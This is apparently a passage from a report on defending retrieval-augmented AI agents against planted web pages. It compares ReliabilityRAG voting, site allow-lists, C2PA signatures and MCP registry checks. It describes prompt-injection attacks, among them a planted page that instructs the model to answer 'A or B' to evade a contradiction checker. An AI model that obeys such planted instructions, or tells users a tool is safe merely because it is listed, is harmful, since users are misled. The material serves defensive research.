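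Suppose two hospitals rank first and second and say that water with meals is harmless, while two blogs rank third and fourth and say it isn't. The groups are the same size, so the hospitals win on rank. If the blogs ranked first and second, they would win instead.

Because the model reads whole pages in the last step, ReliabilityRAG loses less detail than keyword voting. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, its biographies scored 80.1 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81.0 for ordinary RAG. It may do poorly on questions that require several pages, since it discards any page that doesn't answer the question on its own.

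Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the relevant pages are planted, the software selects exactly the honest pages. For a checker that sometimes errs, they assume that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and that the checker's error rates are low. The chance of selecting a planted page then shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows. Both proofs depend on honest pages broadly agreeing, which may not happen on a disputed question.

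Neither proof needs rank, which only breaks ties. Rank matters far more in the version for 50 pages. It draws 20 samples of two pages each, and the chance of drawing the page at rank *i* is proportional to 0.9^(*i* − 1). The first page therefore has about a 10% chance on each draw, and the last about 0.06%. The model answers from each sample, and the software looks for the largest group of samples whose answers agree. If the planted pages have a combined weight of η, then:

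chance that a sample contains no planted page = (1 − η)²

This has to exceed one half, so η must stay below about 0.29. With enough samples and a perfect contradiction checker, the system could tolerate planted pages at every rank from 13 to 50, but not four planted pages at ranks 1 to 4.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 100 news questions with ten results and at most one false page, using the simpler version of ReliabilityRAG.

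| Method | No attack | False page at rank 1 | False page at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG performed best under attack and lost almost no performance when there was no attack. With Mistral 7B, it took a median of 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG. The version for 50 pages was more vulnerable when the malicious page ranked high. A page of injected instructions misled Mistral on about 22% of news questions from rank 1 and 1% from rank 50. The rank 1 result was worse than RobustRAG's.

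These experiments don't test the argument about search engines, because they didn't use Google's ranking. Shen and colleagues collected Google's snippets, reordered them with a model that judges relevance, and then put the false page at whatever rank they wanted to test. The results show that the system discounts low-ranked pages, so they leave open whether attackers' pages would rank low. If a developer also reorders results by relevance, an attacker may only need to write text that matches the question well to rank high, and the system would then give that page more weight.

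ReliabilityRAG reduces the risk of trusting a page merely because it is available, but it relies on search rank. The case for using rank is weakest for queries like "best digestive enzyme", where sellers work hardest to raise their rankings.

Shen and colleagues tried an attack meant to get past the contradiction checker. If the right answer was A and the false one B, the planted page contained an instruction to answer "A or B", which the checker rarely treats as contradicting A. When ranked first, such a page reached the selected group in 72.4% of cases, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually still chose A. The researchers also describe, but didn't test, a page that produces an innocent answer when the model reads it alone and a false one when the model reads it with others.

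### Allowed-site lists

A developer can limit which sites the agent reads instead of limiting what each page can do. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 allowed domains and applies no filter by default. Only its newer search tool supports such filters, according to its developer guide. Anthropic lets developers give Claude's search tool a list of allowed or blocked domains, but not both. With an allowed list, the tool excludes every other site, according to Google Cloud's instructions for using Claude.

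A developer building a health assistant could limit the agent's searches to mayoclinic.org and a few dozen other medical sites. The two lifestyle blogs would then never enter the agent's context, however well they ranked. A page's appearance in the results would also be some evidence that it is reliable, because a person had vetted the site. The agent could still trust the first result too much.

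An allowed-site list limits which questions the agent can answer. A list of hospitals is useless for finding a restaurant near Austin, and it leaves out good specialist blogs as well as bad ones. Suppose the listed sites have a good page for 70% of users' questions and the open web has one for 95%. If the agent always answers correctly from the listed sites, the list gives more correct answers only if bad pages would mislead the agent on more than about 26% of the questions that the open web can answer. That threshold is lower if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it might with drug doses. The agent must also report when it finds no approved source, or it may fill the gap from memory.

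Blocking individual sites loses less coverage than using an allowed-site list but gives weaker protection, since an attacker can move to a new address. Developers should also check that a block works. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests with GPT-5.4 mini. The report concerns only blocked-site lists.

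An attacker who knows about an allowed list will try to publish on a site on it. The Cornell Tech experiment with planted text on sites such as Reddit suggests how well this could work, although it wasn't designed to test such lists. If Reddit is on the list, the filter won't stop a planted comment there, and it won't stop content from a hacked government website on the list either. OpenAI's list also covers subdomains automatically, according to the software library LangChain, so a developer who allows a university's domain may also admit its students' personal pages.

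### Proof of origin

A digital signature can show who published a page and whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose Mayo Clinic signs an article about digestion. Its software calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. A separate organisation, called a certification authority, has already confirmed that the key belongs to Mayo Clinic. A search tool could check that the file still matches the hash and that Mayo Clinic's key produced the signature.

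The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for attaching such signed records, called Content Credentials, to images, recordings and documents. The *Content Credentials* specification uses signatures to make tampering evident. According to C2PA's introduction to the standard, once a certification authority has put an identity in a signing credential, nobody else can alter that identity, not even the credential's owner.

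The blogger could sign her post too, and the signature would be just as valid. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), Content Credentials show only that the recorded information about a file's origin is well formed and hasn't been tampered with, not whether it is true. A credential therefore doesn't fully confirm the file's history, let alone the article's claims about stomach acid.

Signatures still help with forged names, because an impostor can't sign with Mayo Clinic's key. A signature could also stay with an article when it is syndicated, unlike the original publisher's web address. Signatures would do little against a scammer who invents a "Digestive Health Institute" and signs under that name.

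A voting system could also count signers instead of pages, so six pages signed by one author would get one vote. This would make a coordinated attack more expensive but would not prevent it, because an attacker can acquire several identities. The authority that issues an ordinary website certificate checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, and domain names are cheap.

The drawbacks of signing are mostly practical. Publishers have to sign their pages, and agents can't treat unsigned pages as false without rejecting much of the web. Search tools also tend to convert pages to plain text, which would no longer match the signed file. A tool would have to check the signature before converting the page, then pass the result to the model.

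That message could mislead a model. Models tend to favour named sources even when the names are invented, so they might also treat a valid signature as evidence that a page is reliable. An attacker could then sign false pages under a respectable-sounding name, without having to break the signature. An experiment would have to include such pages to measure the risk. Researchers have studied attacks far more than this kind of protection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, but only four mainly about protecting stored documents, proving their origin, or tracing a bad answer to its source.

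### Registries of agent tools

An agent looking for software faces the same problem. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Programs that offer tools this way are called MCP servers, and the official MCP Registry lists them.

The registry was designed for finding servers, not for vetting them. Its launch announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes the listings as self-reported by the servers' maintainers. Marketplaces that build on the registry choose what to show users, and companies can run private versions with stricter rules.

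The Model Context Protocol registry lets only the owner of a GitHub account or web domain publish under that name, according to its documentation. A stranger can't publish a tool under Mayo Clinic's domain, but can publish one under their own domain. The registry relies on the sites that store the code and on the marketplaces for security scanning.

The Model Context Protocol's moderation policy calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A tool that works as advertised but gives bad health advice could presumably stay.

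For one type of package, publishers must also supply a hash of the file. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry doesn't check this hash, but the user's software does before installing the package. This catches a file that someone has swapped or altered, but not one that was already malicious when the publisher calculated the hash.

This division of work makes sense because a small project can't inspect every program, and strict checks would keep out new developers. It also separates finding a tool from trusting it, provided that somebody does the vetting. A marketplace that copies the whole list without adding checks helps users find tools but doesn't protect them from unsafe ones. An agent could make the same mistake by telling a user that a tool is safe because it is in the "official" registry.

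Name checks offer little protection against an attacker who uses a new name. Registering the invented skills from the SearchGEO test would have made GPT-5.4 mini's recommendations look better supported without making the software any safer. In May 2025, Socket, a software security company, quoted a maintainer of the registry who said that the developers would defer code scanning and measures against "tool poisoning" until after the first version.
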